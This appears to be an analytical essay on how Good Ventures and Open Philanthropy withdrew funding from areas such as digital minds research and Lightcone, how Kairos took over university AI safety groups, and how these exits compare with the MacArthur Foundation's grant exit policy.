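In late 2024, Lightcone had about $200,000 in the bank and needed $3 million for the next 12 months. It raised a little over $2.1 million by 19 January 2025. Good Ventures was only one cause of the shortage. Lightcone had also lost FTX's support and, in a settlement, returned about half of what FTX had given it. A loan-like arrangement to pay for the settlement had halved its income from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The following winter, Lightcone needed about $2 million more and expected to close if it raised less than $1.4 million.

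#### Moskovitz's reasons

Good Ventures' official reason was that its leaders were "stretched too thin", because each new area took time and energy to understand. In the forum discussion, Moskovitz added that attention, stress and political influence were "more finite than capital". He had chosen to stop funding areas where he had little conviction and expected a lot of trouble.

Many participants took this to mean that he was protecting his reputation. He objected, saying he wanted to take responsibility for what his money did and was tired of finding out that he had paid to give a platform to someone he loathed. He worried that work on digital minds would make people think AI safety was about machines becoming conscious, when AI could cause a catastrophe in many other ways. He still hoped another donor would fund that work.

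He also explained why he had cut whole areas. He first tried to remove individual problems, but found that his impression of a grant when it was made didn't predict the outcomes he later disliked. He didn't have time to know every grantee, and he no longer trusted Open Philanthropy's judgement enough to rely on it for these decisions.

Their main disagreement was over Habryka's request that he let staff judge Lightcone by its effect on AI risk, which both wanted to reduce. Excluding a whole area saves the donor from examining each grant, but it also rules out grants he would have liked if he had. Habryka thought Good Ventures was giving up some of the most valuable work in the field. Berger accepted that staff could no longer make a "non-trivial" share of their best grants through Open Philanthropy, but said that whether the change was "huge" was a matter of judgement.

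#### Whether the exits were too abrupt

Berger apologised to the affected grantees for "the negative surprise" and for Open Philanthropy's failure to anticipate it better. In the same post, he warned about relying on one funder and said Open Philanthropy would speed up its efforts to work with other donors. By 2025, donors other than Good Ventures provided roughly a fifth of the money Open Philanthropy directed.

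One forum participant inferred from the word "surprise" that the exits might be too fast. He argued that a donor leaving for reasons unrelated to its grantees' work should be patient, because its earlier money helped put them in a difficult position, though he did not think past grants obliged it to keep giving. He compared the exits to a mass layoff. US rules require more notice for a mass layoff than for a single dismissal, because many people then look for similar jobs in the same place.

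The comparison fits grantees well. Suppose ten groups in a small field each lose $500,000 in the same month, and the remaining donors can find an extra $2 million, enough for four of them. If only one group had lost its grant, those donors could easily have replaced it. The participant didn't know how much time the grantees had been given, though, and neither Good Ventures nor Open Philanthropy has published the timetable.

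Defenders of the decision replied that Moskovitz and Tuna could choose what to stand behind. Moskovitz wrote that he wanted "agency over our grants", and even Habryka conceded that it was their money. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks Good Ventures had to keep funding digital minds research. But it doesn't settle how quickly a donor should leave, since a donor who insists on leaving can still fund another year of work.

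Good Ventures could have afforded to give every affected grantee one more year at the old level, which would have cost less than 5% of a year's giving. The main drawback for Moskovitz would have been another year of association with work he didn't want to answer for. That might be a serious objection to funding a group whose speakers or publications he strongly disliked. It is a much weaker objection to funding insect welfare, where his stated concern was the missed chance to help chickens, cows or pigs instead.

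#### The partial reversal

On 1 October 2025, Open Philanthropy announced that Good Ventures would again consider its recommendations on digital minds. Good Ventures would also consider more right-of-centre AI policy work and some smaller areas, such as research on humanity's long-term future, case by case. Open Philanthropy hadn't yet decided which team would handle digital minds or whether to invite applications. *Digital Minds in 2025*, a review of the field, listed the change among new sources of funding.

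After this change, groups that had already lost support could apply again. Open Philanthropy did not announce automatic renewals or compensation, and said the change was not "a huge update" because it now worked with more donors anyway. The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, may have become eligible again, although nobody has publicly linked its July 2024 exit grant to the original decision.

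The announcement brought Lightcone no obvious benefit. It didn't mention the rationality community, and Lightcone reported in its appeal that winter that Coefficient Giving still seemed unable to recommend grants to it. The announcement didn't mention wild animals or invertebrates either.

### Kairos takes over the university groups

In July 2025, Open Philanthropy closed its funding programme for university groups and passed most of the AI safety groups to Kairos, which already supported student organisers. The closure took effect the day it was announced. Open Philanthropy said it still thought the groups' work was extremely valuable, but it preferred to move small grants to other organisations when it could, and expected Kairos to give organisers more active support.

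Covarrubias and Topaz (2025) wrote in *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship* that the bar for acceptance would be broadly similar to the old programme's, with slightly different criteria, and that groups would receive about as much as they would have under that programme. Organisers who wanted money without mentoring could apply for it separately at any time of year.

The way groups received the money changed more. A group without its own legal entity would get a payment card with a spending limit through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. Previously, the money had gone to an organiser's bank account. Kairos expected the cards to be quicker and to simplify organisers' taxes. It offered each group in the fellowship $500 at first and more once the organisers had drafted a budget with a mentor. It had not yet decided how to pay graduate students' stipends.

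These terms protected the groups as a whole better than they protected any single group. Organisers still had to apply, and the first fellowship deadline was 6 August, 15 days after the announcement. A group that Open Philanthropy had liked could fail to meet the new criteria. Kairos also didn't say where its money would come from. If most of it comes from Coefficient Giving, the groups have a new grantmaker but still depend on the same funder.

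### Comparing the three with MacArthur's exit policy

| | Notice | Transition money | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher bar, 2022–23 | general warning; "time to plan" | no fixed amount | method and percentages, but no tiers |
| Good Ventures, 2024 | grantees told before the public | no public commitment | general reasons, but no list of areas |
| Kairos, 2025 | none before the closing date | new funder, similar amounts | reasons and successor named |

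The university groups got the least public notice and probably needed it least, since another funder was ready to take applications. Good Ventures' grantees were in the weakest position because they had no replacement funder and other donors had no official list of them.

The MacArthur Foundation, a large American funder, planned this kind of exit in more detail. In 2015 its president, Julia Stasch, began to close major programmes, including those on housing and juvenile justice. Inside Philanthropy's *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (2023) describes the four approaches that she and her staff devised:

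- **Simple ending.** MacArthur let a grant finish if the grantee could manage without it, as with early-stage work or a single project.
- **Tie-off grants.** Groups with a longer relationship received money over several years. MacArthur set the amount and the length after close discussion with each group.
- **Legacy grants.** When a long-standing programme closed, MacArthur spent three or four years protecting what it had achieved and introducing grantees to other funders. This could cost more than the programme had before.
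- **Capstone grants.** Some grantees received a last, time-limited investment to prepare them for the future. In Mexico, MacArthur made a final push to give midwives a secure place in the national health system.

The account is Stasch's own and includes no MacArthur grantee's view, so it is better evidence of the policy than of its results. Other funders in the article set simpler standards. Open Society Foundations offered up to 18 months of support when it restructured in 2021, and the head of the Kataly Foundation recommends at least a year's notice and an explanation.

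MacArthur's approach starts with the harm to the grantee, unlike the farm animal programme's usual extra year. A group that had only hoped for a digital minds grant would get nothing under MacArthur's approach. Lightcone, which had relied on Open Philanthropy for years, would probably have qualified for a tie-off grant. Digital minds researchers who already had support might have benefited most from introductions to Longview and the other donors who later funded the field.

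The policy would be hardest to apply to an exit like Good Ventures'. MacArthur wanted to concentrate its money elsewhere and was happy to celebrate its old grantees' achievements, but a donor who is leaving because he doesn't want to be held responsible for the work is unlikely to agree to fund it for three or four more years. He could still pay for one final year at once, give the grantee his reasons, and let staff tell other donors which groups are looking for money.
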